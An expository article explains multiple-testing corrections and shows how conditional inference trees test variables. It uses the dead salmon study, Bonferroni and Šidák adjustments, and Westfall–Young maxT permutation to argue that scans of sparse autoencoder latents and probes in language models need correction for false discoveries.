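# Multiple-testing corrections from conditional inference trees and the search for features, probes and circuits in neural networks

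## Why searching many features produces false findings

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, and much of their work is search. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a small language model represents sentiment, meaning whether a sentence is favourable or unfavourable. She has 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews and a tool that breaks the model's internal state into 32,768 units. She runs every sentence through the model, ranks the units by how much their activity differs between favourable and unfavourable sentences, and reports the top one as the model's sentiment feature.

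These numbers of units and sentences come from *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), which studied Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The researcher's top unit may be a real finding, or it may have ranked first among 32,768 units by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and one of their remedies comes from the conditional inference tree, a kind of decision tree.

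### Activations, features, probes and circuits

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. The numbers at any intermediate point are the model's activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After layer three, the stream is the sum of the input and the outputs of the first three layers.

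A feature is a direction or unit in these activations that researchers take to represent something. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets a stricter standard, requiring that a feature's activity both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. A scan like the one above tests only whether the activity predicts the concept.

Single neurons tend to make poor features, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this. An SAE is a second, smaller network that takes an activation vector h, encodes it as a much longer vector z, and decodes z into an approximation ĥ of the original. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

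‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second, with a weight λ, pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Only a few latents are active on any given word, and the hope is that each stands for one thing. No term in the objective refers to sentiment or to any other concept, though. The meaning comes afterwards, when somebody goes looking through the latents for it.

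A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a known property from the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) runs the model on every prompt, keeps the activations at the last token (the last word or word fragment), fits the classifier, and scores it on examples it has not seen. Repeating this at every layer and keeping the best layer is also a search.

A candidate here is anything a search examines and could report: a latent, a neuron, a layer, a probe or a circuit. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Automated methods for finding circuits often scan many candidates and refine the hypothesis as they go. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives this as the reason for its statistical method.

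Researchers commonly search many latents and report the best one. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that practitioners rank latents by correlation, by difference in class means or by a separate test on each one. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) selects latents for a concept by their mean activation difference and focuses on the single best. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, also reports the best single latent for each concept, on the grounds that people usually read and steer SAE features that way. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent for each of 61 tasks and recorded the best score. Their largest autoencoder, trained on GPT-4's activations, had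 16 million latents.

None of this is a mistake in itself, since Gao and colleagues wanted to score the autoencoder as a whole and made no claim about the best-scoring latent. But adding latents tends to improve the best score even if the added latents are pure noise. The size of the improvement depends on the number of labelled examples.

### One test, then thousands

For a single latent, the null hypothesis is that its activity has no association with sentiment. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

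A permutation test obtains that probability by shuffling the labels. Take eight sentences, four favourable and four unfavourable, and a latent with activations of 5, 6, 7 and 9 on the favourable ones and 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the rest. The two means differ by 5.25. If the latent has nothing to do with sentiment, the labels could as easily have fallen on the sentences in any other arrangement, and there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight count as favourable. Only one of the 70 gives a difference as large as 5.25 in that direction. So p is 1/70, or about 0.014, comfortably under the conventional threshold of 0.05. (With thousands of sentences nobody lists every arrangement; a computer draws a large random sample of them.)

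That looks like decent evidence for one latent chosen in advance. But if we test 32,768 latents unrelated to sentiment on the same eight sentences, and each latent has eight distinct activations, about 468 will separate the two groups just as cleanly.

The general arithmetic is short. A threshold of 0.05 accepts a one-in-twenty risk of a false positive on each true null hypothesis. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, work through the case of 50 variables, none of which matters. The probability that all 50 tests correctly come out negative is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, so the probability of at least one false positive is

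1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.923.

This quantity is the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false finding among all the tests. If a thousand laboratories each ran such a scan on fresh data, about 923 would report one or more findings, all of them false.

For the SAE, the expected number of false positives is more informative. If none of the 32,768 latents tracks sentiment, testing each at 0.05 would yield an average of 32,768 × 0.05 ≈ 1,638 false positives. With 16 million latents, the average would be 800,000.

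The formula behind 0.923 assumes independent tests. If the 50 variables were copies of one another, the 50 tests would amount to one and the probability would be 0.05. SAE latents lie somewhere between these cases, since Barez and colleagues list duplicate latents, which tend to activate together, among the known faults of SAEs. The expected count of 1,638 doesn't depend on independence, but it assumes that every latent has the full 5% chance of a false positive. A latent that never fires on the researcher's sentences can't produce one. Such dead latents can be common. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no steps to prevent it. For a sparse dictionary, 1,638 is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the average number of false positives.

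The researcher in the example reported only the best latent, and in a large search the best p-value is usually far below 0.05 even if every latent is null. With 32,768 independent null latents, half of all scans will produce a best p-value below about 0.00002. The size of the best chance correlation between a latent and the sentiment label depends heavily on the number of sentences. By a rough normal approximation, it would typically be around 0.4 with 100 sentences and around 0.07 with 4,096. A strong correlation found in thousands of labelled examples is therefore much less likely to be due to chance than one found in a few dozen, even if both came from searching the same SAE.

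A language model plausibly represents sentiment, so some of the null hypotheses are probably false. In that case, a useful measure is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among those reported. Suppose 500 latents track sentiment and the scan catches all of them. The other 32,268 still produce about 1,613 false positives at the 0.05 threshold, so roughly three-quarters of the 2,100 or so latents on the researcher's list are false positives.

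Enkhbayar argues along these lines that most uncorrected sentiment discoveries in an SAE may be false. The arithmetic makes that believable, but the experiment does not measure it directly. Enkhbayar cut the 32,768 latents down to the 512 most active, then applied a method designed to hold the FDR at 0.1, and kept 129. If the method works as designed, on average no more than about 13 of those 129 would be false. Enkhbayar describes the remaining three-quarters of the 512 as noise or spurious correlation, which is too strong, because a latent can also fail the test when its association with sentiment is weak or when another latent carries the same information.

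### The dead salmon

Brain imaging researchers faced this problem earlier. A functional MRI scan divides the head into tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in signal while the subject performs a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest.

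Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight at that threshold. Finding 16 in clusters is not very surprising either, because standard preprocessing blurs neighbouring voxels together, so their false positives tend to occur together. When Bennett and colleagues repeated the analysis with corrections that control the FWER and the FDR, no voxels remained significant, even when they raised the permitted error rate to 0.25.

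The threshold of 0.001 is fifty times stricter than 0.05, and many researchers of the time considered it cautious enough. In the journal version of the study, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging papers from 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. They found that 193 of 260 had done so in the journal *NeuroImage*, and 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, it changed how researchers think about correction in brain imaging.

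Interpretability is at an earlier stage. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review by statisticians, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) note that SAE analyses now produce tens of millions of candidate features, and they call for multiple-testing frameworks suited to screening thousands of neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the dead salmon fMRI study, collects cases in which standard methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

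### Three questions about a selected latent

When a scan turns up a promising latent, it is easy to run together three questions that need different evidence.

To show that a search found anything at all, a researcher has to reject the global null, the hypothesis that no candidate has any association with the response. The opening example mistakenly judges the top latent as though the researcher had picked it before looking. It should be compared with the best result that 32,768 latents with no association would produce on the same sentences. A multiple-testing correction is the right way to carry out this test, which the salmon result fails.

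Searching many latents can also exaggerate the size of an effect. A latent reaches the top of a ranking partly because of its real effect and partly because noise in the sample happened to raise its score. If the researcher then measures the effect on the same sentences, the measurement includes that noise, and the effect will tend to look larger than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Bennett and colleagues distinguish it from the multiple comparisons problem. Correction limits how many false voxels are selected, but it doesn't fix the inflated statistics of the selected voxels. A latent can therefore have a real association with sentiment and still have its effect overestimated.

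A statistical association also doesn't establish what a feature does in the network. Guo and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-2-9B model the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked the relevant latents by a statistical measure of importance, then ablated them one at a time by setting each latent's activation to zero. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first removal had altered the activations four times as much. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it is an illustration, not proof. But they also prove that, without strong assumptions about how the network responds, no statistic that uses only observed activations and outputs can determine what an intervention will do.

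A larger sample or a stricter threshold does not close that gap, because chance does not cause it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats missing corrections and mismatches between the quantity measured and the claim made as separate kinds of failure. In its example of a mismatch, a researcher reads a concept from the activations with a linear probe and reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept.

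The first of these problems, whether a search has found anything, is an old one in building decision trees. A decision tree predicts a response by splitting the data on one variable after another, and each split requires searching all the available variables for the one that looks most useful. Some variable will always rank first, even when none is related to the response, so every split needs a test of whether any of them is.

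## How a conditional inference tree chooses a variable

CART (classification and regression trees), the most popular tree-building method, has no such test. At each node, a group of observations that the tree might divide further, CART tries every split point on every variable and keeps the split that leaves the response most uniform within the two resulting groups. A variable with two values has one possible split. A numeric variable with 100 distinct values has 99, and an unordered category with ten levels has 511. If none of these variables is related to the response, the category is still far more likely than the two-valued variable to produce the best-looking split, because CART tries 511 splits on the category and only one on the two-valued variable.

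The bias appears even in a data set of four observations, with responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two variables unrelated to the response. One variable is binary and divides the observations into two pairs, so it offers one split. The other is numeric with four distinct values, so it offers three. Across all equally likely arrangements, the numeric variable reduces squared error more 64% of the time, the binary variable does so 22% of the time, and the two tie in the other 14%.

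Statisticians have known about this selection bias for decades. *The Power of Unbiased Recursive Partitioning* (Schlosser, Hothorn and Zeileis, 2019) traces the finding to Doyle in 1973 and to Kim and Loh in 2001. To reduce overfitting, CART grows a large tree and then prunes the splits that fail to improve predictions in cross-validation. But *Unbiased recursive partitioning* (Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis, 2004) notes that pruning doesn't remove the selection bias. The bias matters mainly to people who use the tree to learn which variables are important, not just to make predictions.

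Their alternative, the conditional inference tree (CTree), appeared in a journal article in 2006. It separates the two searches by first picking a variable with a significance test, then looking for a split point within that variable alone.

### Testing one variable

Call the response Y and the variables X₁ to X_m. Each variable has its own partial null hypothesis, that the distribution of Y is the same whatever value the variable takes:

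H₀ʲ: D(Y | X_j) = D(Y)

CTree tests the global null, that all m partial nulls hold at once, afresh at every node, using only the observations in that node.

Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis, in *ctree*, the guide to their software, measure the association between the response and each variable with a linear statistic:

T_j = Σᵢ g_j(X_ji) h(Y_i)

The sum runs over the observations in the node, and g_j and h turn raw values into numbers so that the same procedure can handle many kinds of data. If the variable and the response are both numeric, g_j and h can leave them unchanged, and T_j is a sum of products. If either one is categorical with K levels, each of its values becomes a row of K entries, with a one marking the observation's level and zeros elsewhere, and T_j becomes a list of numbers. h can also replace the response with its ranks or, for survival times, with scores that allow for patients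 who left the study early.

CTree judges T_j by a permutation test. Nobody has to do the shuffling, though, because Strasser and Weber derived formulas in 1999 for the mean and covariance of T_j over all possible permutations. For a numeric variable x and a numeric response y they reduce to

μ = n x̄ ȳ

σ² = Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)² / (n − 1)

where n is the number of observations in the node. A little algebra shows that (T − μ)²/σ² equals (n − 1)r², where r is the ordinary correlation coefficient. So in the plainest case CTree ranks variables by the size of their correlation with the response.

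We can check the normal approximation on the eight sentences in the opening section. If the favourable sentences are coded as 1 and the others as 0, T is the sum of the latent's activations on the favourable sentences, 5 + 6 + 7 + 9 = 27. Over all 70 arrangements of the labels, T has a mean of 16.5 and a standard deviation of 4.44, so the observed value is 2.37 standard deviations above the mean. The normal approximation gives a P-value of 0.018, while the exact value is 2/70, or 0.029. The exact value is twice the earlier figure of 1/70 because CTree's statistic ignores the direction of the difference, so the mirror-image arrangement also counts. Eight observations are too few for the approximation to work well, but it improves as the node grows.

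When T_j is a list, the algorithm has to boil it down to one number. Write V_j for its permutation covariance matrix. The maximum statistic takes the component that lies furthest from its mean, measured in standard deviations:

c_max = max over k of |(T_j − μ_j)_k| / √(V_j)_kk

The quadratic statistic combines all the components and allows for the correlations between them:

c_quad = (T_j − μ_j) V_j⁺ (T_j − μ_j)ᵀ

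Here V_j⁺ is a generalised inverse. An ordinary inverse may not exist because the entries that encode a category always add up to one, so any one of them is redundant given the rest. In large samples, c_quad follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are non-redundant components. The software uses the quadratic form by default.

These statistics are not comparable between variables, because a variable with more components tends to have a larger c_quad. The statistician Strobl gives the example of choosing between gender, which has two categories, and age, which has ten. Suppose the response is numeric and both variables have a c_quad of 9. Gender has one degree of freedom, so its P-value is 0.0027. Age has nine, so its P-value is 0.44. CTree chooses the variable with the smallest P-value, which removes the advantage age would have in CART.

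### Correcting for the number of variables

CTree adjusts each P-value for the number of variables, m:

adjusted P_j = 1 − (1 − P_j)^m

This is the probability of finding at least one P-value as small as P_j if all m variables are unrelated to the response and their tests are independent. The same calculation gave 0.923 for 50 tests at 0.05. The software calls it the Bonferroni adjustment, but statisticians usually use that name for multiplying the P-value by m and credit this formula to Šidák. The two methods give nearly the same result for small P-values. Multiplying by m keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 0.05 however the tests depend on one another, while with the Šidák formula the rate could reach 0.0513 under the worst possible dependence.

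Every P-value at a node gets the same adjustment, so the adjustment doesn't affect how the variables rank, only whether the node splits. If the smallest adjusted P-value is below a chosen level α, 0.05 by default, the node splits on that variable. Otherwise the global null is not rejected and the node becomes terminal. This rule addresses a complaint that Hothorn and colleagues quote from Mingers in 1987, that the older kind of algorithm "has no concept of statistical significance". It also makes α the main control on the size of the tree. On 116 days of ozone measurements with five candidate variables, the default α gives a tree with five terminal nodes, and an α of 0.001 gives a tree with two terminal nodes.

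The guide works through a simulated example with 150 observations, 50 in each of the classes A, B and C. The variable x1 is normally distributed noise, shifted upwards by 1 for class A, and x2 is noise unrelated to the class. The response has three categories, one of them redundant, so each test has two degrees of freedom and the P-value for a test statistic c is exp(−c/2).

| Variable | c_quad | Raw P-value | Adjusted for two variables |
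|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 22.99 | 0.0000102 | 0.0000203 |
| x2 | 4.10 | 0.129 | 0.241 |

The software prints only the adjusted P-values, so correcting them again as if they were raw would adjust for the same search twice. The tree splits on x1 at 0.826, with 96 observations at or below that value and 54 above it. It then repeats both tests within each group. The smallest adjusted P-values in the two groups are 0.213 and 0.427, so the tree stops splitting.

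That is the right outcome, since x1 separates class A from the rest and x2 has no effect. But the result depends on the number of candidate variables. If x1 had been one of 32,768 candidates, the number of latents in the sentiment scan, the correction would have raised its P-value from 0.0000102 to 0.28, and the tree would not have split.

### Choosing the split point

After CTree chooses a variable, it computes a standardised two-sample statistic for every way of dividing that variable's values into two sets, and keeps the division with the largest statistic. It calculates no P-value at this stage, so the evidence behind a split supports the choice of variable but not the choice of threshold. In the guide's example, the probability of class A rises smoothly with x1, so there is no true threshold that 0.826 could estimate, and another 150 observations from the same process would give a different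 number.

Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, built a version that also tests the threshold, using a second permutation test corrected for the number of thresholds. They warn against reading the second test's score as a valid P-value for the chosen split, because the tree has already used the same data to choose the variable.

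Size limits can also make a node terminal, regardless of significance. By default, the software doesn't consider splitting a node with fewer than 20 observations, and each new group must contain at least seven. In a survey about mammography, the software didn't split one group of 91 women because only five of them reported a family history of breast cancer, too few to form a new group.

A more serious consequence of choosing the variable before the split point is that the first stage can miss a variable that the second would have found useful. The default test for a numeric variable looks for a linear trend. Suppose x takes the values from −3 to 3 equally often and the response is exactly x². The correlation is zero, so T equals its permutation mean and the P-value is 1. Unless another variable is significant, the tree stops splitting, even though x completely determines the response. CART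 would have found a split on x. CTree has an optional test that can detect this kind of relationship. It takes the largest two-sample statistic over all split points and compares it with the largest obtained after shuffling. This test is slower because the software has no formula for its P-value and has to do the shuffling.

### Formulas or actual shuffling

CTree's tests are permutation tests, but by default the software uses the permutation mean and covariance with a large-sample distribution instead of actually permuting the data. *A Toolkit for Recursive Partytioning* (Hothorn and Zeileis, 2026), the July 2026 manual for the R package partykit, documents the alternatives.

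| Setting | Source of the P-value | Adjusted for the number of variables? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni (default) | Large-sample formula | Yes |
| Univariate | Large-sample formula | No |
| MonteCarlo | Random permutations, 9,999 by default | No |
| Bonferroni and MonteCarlo together | Random permutations | Yes |
| Teststatistic | None; compares raw statistics | No |

A user might choose MonteCarlo (the third row) expecting a more exact version of the default, but she loses the correction for multiple testing unless she also requests Bonferroni. The guide's demonstration of the test over split points uses MonteCarlo alone. Its ozone tree grows from five terminal nodes to eight, and some of that growth may come from dropping the adjustment for five variables rather than from the better test.

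According to an older note in the guide, partykit does not implement resampling at all, but this is no longer true. The note refers to a more refined method, in which each shuffle of the responses is used for all the variables together and the smallest P-value is recorded. That method accounts for correlations between variables, and the manual lists no setting for it. The manual describes version 1.2-29, but by 8 November the R Project (2026) was running its checks on version 1.3-2.

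Shuffling also assumes that the responses are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis any ordering of them is equally likely. Ozone readings from the same month resemble each other, which breaks this assumption. The software can restrict the shuffling to observations within the same cluster, here the same month, though the manual labels this option highly experimental. When Hothorn and colleagues use it, the statistic for temperature falls from 56.1 to 47.8 and the one for wind from 41.6 to 33.0. Both remain clearly significant, but a weaker result might have lost significance.

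### What CTree guarantees

In this literature, "unbiased" means that each variable is equally likely to be chosen when none is associated with the response. The tree's estimates of effects can still be biased, because the difference between the two groups after a split is subject to the winner's curse. Correcting that bias requires other methods.

Even in the narrow sense, the property is only approximate. If we compare the variables in the same four observations by their exact permutation P-values, using correlation for the numeric one, the numeric variable has the smaller P-value 47% of the time and the binary one 42%, with 11% ties. If a coin toss settles the ties, the numeric variable is chosen 53% of the time and the binary one 47%, compared with 71% and 29% under CART's rule. The remaining imbalance arises because, with so few observations, the binary variable can only produce P-values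 of 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Equal treatment also requires the variables to be unrelated to one another. Suppose two of three irrelevant variables are identical. These two always have the same P-value, so they tie for the smallest about half the time, and the third variable has the smallest the other half. A variable with many near-duplicates is therefore less likely to be selected, though this is not a fault in the test.

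The second guarantee concerns false splits. If the response is unrelated to every variable, the tree can only grow by making an error at its first node, and the probability of that is at most α. Milletich and colleagues prove a version of this for P-values that come from B random permutations. They use

P = (1 + number of shuffled statistics at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the observed arrangement among the possible ones. Under the null hypothesis, the observed statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1, so P falls at or below any level α with probability at most α. Applying the Bonferroni correction to m such P-values limits the chance of a false split at that node to α. Adding one also means that P can't go below 1/(B + 1). With 9,999 permutations this minimum is 0.0001, which is smaller than 0.05/m only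 if m is less than 500.

The theorem holds only if the list of variables and the number of permutations are fixed without using the responses in the node. It covers one node at a time and assumes that no variable there has any effect. Milletich and colleagues state that it does not extend to a fitted tree, a forest or the P-value of a selected feature. Nodes below the first are a harder case because the algorithm used the responses to create them.

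Errors also accumulate over the tree, since m counts the variables at a node and nothing corrects for the number of nodes. Suppose seven genuine splits divide the data into eight groups, and within each group the response is pure noise. CTree has to test every group before it can stop. If the eight tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of error, the probability of at least one false split is

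1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

A P-value of 0.04 is adequate for the split at the top of a large tree, but a researcher who finds one odd-looking split deep inside the tree should not accept the same P-value without correction.

Each partial null concerns one variable on its own. If X₁ drives the response and X₂ is only correlated with X₁, the partial null for X₂ is still false, so splitting on X₂ is not a false positive by CTree's standard. In a modest sample, X₂ may even have the smaller P-value. The test establishes an association but does not identify which of several related variables is responsible for it.

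### How often it finds the right variable

The guarantees against false splits are useful only if the test also detects real effects, since a procedure that never split would make no false splits. Schlosser and colleagues compared CTree with two other methods that choose the variable before the split point. MOB (model-based recursive partitioning) fits a statistical model in each node and checks whether its parameters change as a variable increases. GUIDE also fits a model, but it reduces each residual (the gap between the observed and predicted response) to its sign, divides each variable's values into four bins, and runs a chi-squared test on the table of signs by bins.

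They simulated data in which a response depended linearly on a regressor. The intercept, the slope or both changed abruptly when one variable passed a threshold, and nine other variables were noise. For each effect size, they generated 100 datasets of 250 observations and counted how often each method gave the correct variable the smallest P-value and that P-value was below 0.05.

When the threshold was at the median and the intercept changed, all the methods did about equally well, with CTree and MOB slightly ahead. They all did worse with the threshold at the 90th percentile, where MOB was clearly best, CTree came second, and GUIDE did poorly even with large effects. CTree did worse there because its statistic is linear, and a step at the 90th percentile of a uniformly distributed variable has a correlation of only 0.52 with that variable, compared with 0.87 for a step at the median. MOB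 loses less because it searches for the best split point during the test. When Schlosser and colleagues replaced the abrupt change with a gradual one, CTree beat MOB.

The most striking result was that GUIDE had no power when only the slope changed, even with the threshold at the median. A change in slope raises some residuals and lowers others, leaving their average unchanged, so GUIDE's test had nothing to detect. Giving GUIDE the model's scores, which include the product of the residual and the regressor, largely fixed this. Outside trees, too, a test can have a valid error rate and still be unable to detect the effect that the researcher cares about, in which case a non-significant result means very little.

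Power matters more for CTree than for a method that prunes, because CTree cannot recover if it stops splitting too early. In a second simulation, with two genuine splits, growing a large tree and pruning it afterwards made up for much of GUIDE's weakness. With this approach, a useful variable needs only the smallest P-value to be chosen, even if that P-value is not significant.

### Using the tree to select features

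Milletich and colleagues tested conditional inference trees on ranking a dataset's features by usefulness, a task closer to an interpretability scan. Each method ranked the features on training data. The researchers then gave standard predictors the top 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 features and scored their predictions on held-out data. partykit's single conditional inference tree came 16th of 17 methods over 22 classification datasets and 17th of 18 over eight regression datasets. An ordinary CART tree came eighth and sixth, respectively.

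The corrected test did poorly on a task that did not suit it. The benchmark ranked features by how many times the tree had split on them, so a tree that stops after four splits can rank at most four features. All the others tie at zero, and a fixed rule that ignores the response fills the remaining 46 places in a top 50. The benchmark also rewards any feature that helps prediction and does not measure how many of the listed features are false. The result doesn't contradict the 2004 finding that CTree predicts as well as exhaustive search, because Hothorn and colleagues tested how well the whole tree predicts, not how well it produces long lists of features.

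A forest, which grows many trees on random samples of the data and pools their splits, does better on such a task. The version by Milletich and colleagues ranked fourth in classification and third in regression. Using only one tree reduced its classification accuracy, averaged over classes, by 0.061.

However, the forest's ranking has no error guarantee, and partykit's forest isn't designed to provide one. By default, it uses unadjusted P-values and a splitting threshold so lenient that a non-significant result never prevents a split. Strobl found that sampling with replacement makes importance scores unreliable for comparing variables of different types, even if each tree uses an unbiased test. Partykit's forest therefore draws 63.2% of the observations without replacement.

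Milletich and colleagues simulated datasets of 250 observations with between 100 and 1,000 features, at most ten of them informative. In classification, a single tree that tested every feature at every node made all of its splits on informative features. A forest of 1,000 trees that tested a random subset of features at each node made only 33% of its splits on informative ones, compared with 92% for a forest that tested every feature. With 1,000 features, two of them informative, the random-subset forest made 9% of its splits on informative features and the other forest made 100%. If a node's subset contains no informative feature, any split there is false. The correction at that node accounts only for the number of features in the subset, not for the chances of error at other nodes and in the other 999 trees.

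## Applying the tree's test to a scan of features or probes

The top node of a conditional inference tree holds all the observations, and CTree's test there does not depend on anything further down the tree. The test needs a list of variables and a response whose values are exchangeable if no variable matters. A scan of a language model can supply both.

| In CTree | In a scan of a language model |
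|---|---|
| Observation | One prompt |
| Response | A concept label for the prompt, or something the model does when it reads the prompt |
| Variable | The activity of one latent or neuron, or the output of one probe |
| Top node | The whole set of prompts |
| Partial null | The label is unrelated to this latent |
| Global null | The label is unrelated to every latent |
| Splitting on the best variable | Reporting the best latent |
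| Stopping | Reporting nothing |

The response could be a sentiment label or, in a study of the model's behaviour, the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A latent has an activation for every token, so the researcher first reduces these to one number per prompt, such as the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. She can skip CTree's second step, choosing a split point, because she only wants to know which latents are associated with the response.

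No published study seems to have used CTree on features from inside a language model. Milletich and colleagues benchmarked it for feature selection in general, and Enkhbayar tested SAE latents with a different method. The case for using CTree on latents therefore rests on argument rather than testing. The argument about false findings is mathematical and holds for latents as well as for ozone readings. Experiments have yet to show how often the test would detect real features among tens of thousands of sparse, skewed variables.

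### A threshold for 32,768 latents

Take the sentiment scan again, with 32,768 latents and 4,096 prompts, exactly half of them favourable. For each latent, CTree's statistic reduces to a standardised score

z = r √(n − 1) ≈ 64 r

where r is the correlation between the latent's activation and the label, and n is the number of prompts. The adjusted P-value, 1 − (1 − P)³²⁷⁶⁸, is below 0.05 only if

P < 1 − 0.95^(1/32,768) ≈ 1.57 × 10⁻⁶

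By the normal approximation, that means a z of more than 4.80 in either direction, or a correlation of at least 0.075.

Suppose two latents each fire on 400 prompts, and we record only whether they fire. If a latent has nothing to do with sentiment, about 200 of its 400 prompts will be favourable, with a standard deviation of 9.5. Latent A fires on 260 favourable prompts and 140 unfavourable ones, which gives a z of 6.3, a P-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and an adjusted P-value of about 0.000009. Latent B fires on 230 favourable prompts and 170 unfavourable ones. Its P-value of 0.0016 would be good evidence if we had chosen the latent in advance, but about 52 of 32,768 unrelated latents would have a P-value at least that small by chance, and its adjusted P-value is 1 to many decimal places. To pass, a latent that fires on 400 prompts needs at least 246 that are favourable or at least 246 that are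 unfavourable.

A larger search raises the required correlation only slightly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses an SAE at each of a model's 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents. Scanning all of them for sentiment would take 13 times as many tests and lower the p-value threshold to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, but the correlation needed would rise only from 0.075 to 0.083.

These figures rely on the normal approximation in the far tail, where it is least reliable. A permutation test avoids the approximation, but a valid P-value from B shuffles can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). A P-value below 1.57 × 10⁻⁶ therefore requires more than 638,000 shuffles per latent, while the default in partykit's *Control for Conditional Inference Trees* is 9,999.

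For a statistic as simple as a correlation, 638,000 shuffles are feasible. They require about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ additions and multiplications, which one graphics processor can do in a few minutes. But doubling the number of latents doubles both the shuffles needed and the tests in each shuffle, so the computation grows with the square of the number of latents. For the 16 million latents in Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, the computation would be about 240,000 times greater. If every test involves training a probe, even the smaller search is infeasible.

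### Comparing the best latent with the best of each shuffle

Westfall and Young published a way round this in 1993, usually called the maxT method. The researcher shuffles the labels once, recomputes z for every latent with those same shuffled labels, and writes down only the largest absolute value. She repeats this B times. Each number she writes down is the best result of a complete search in which no latent has any real association with the label. For a latent with score z, the adjusted P-value is

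P = (1 + number of shuffles whose largest |z| is at least this latent's |z|) / (B + 1)

No further correction is necessary, because every shuffle already includes the search over all 32,768 latents.

*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) includes an exercise small enough to work by hand. If we treat its three hypotheses as latents, their scores are as follows.

| | Real labels | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 | Shuffle 3 | Shuffle 4 |
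|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Latent 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Latent 3 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Largest | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

Latent 2 scores 6.3, which is above the largest value in every shuffle, so its adjusted P-value is 1/5. Latent 1 scores 6.2, which the largest value in shuffle 2 equals, so its adjusted P-value is 2/5. At a level of 0.2 (the lowest that four shuffles allow), only latent 2 passes.

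With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible P-value is 1/20, or 0.05, so 19 are enough for a valid test at that level, whether the search covers three latents or 32,768. Latent A, with a z of 6.3, would almost certainly exceed all 19 shuffled results.

A test with 19 shuffles can be valid, but its result may depend heavily on which shuffles are drawn. Suppose a latent's adjusted P-value would be 0.01 if we ran every possible shuffle. Each of the 19 then has a 1% chance of matching the latent's real score, and a single match makes the result non-significant, so the researcher would miss the latent 17% of the time. With 999 shuffles she would almost never miss it. Adding more shuffles beyond that helps less. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* reports that more permutations did not in themselves increase power, though they allowed smaller P-values.

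Each shuffle applies to all the latents together, so the method also accounts for correlations between them. Near-duplicate latents rise and fall together, so their largest value tends to be lower than for independent latents, which lowers the threshold. In one dataset Hemerik analyses, Holm's method (a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni) finds 53 significant variables and maxT finds 74. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, prove that no method with a single threshold can do better in very large searches if the dependence stays within small blocks and few candidates have real effects.

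The gain for an SAE may still be modest. If the 32,768 latents were 8,192 sets of four identical copies, the correlation needed would fall from 0.075 to 0.071. With sets of a hundred, it would fall to 0.059. MaxT is useful here mainly because it needs few shuffles and doesn't rely on a formula for the tail.

### Why the smallest P-value is a poor substitute

The resampling method that Hothorn and colleagues mention records the smallest P-value in each shuffle instead of the largest statistic, which helps by putting candidates of different kinds on one scale. But the method loses nearly all its power if the P-values come from the same few shuffles.

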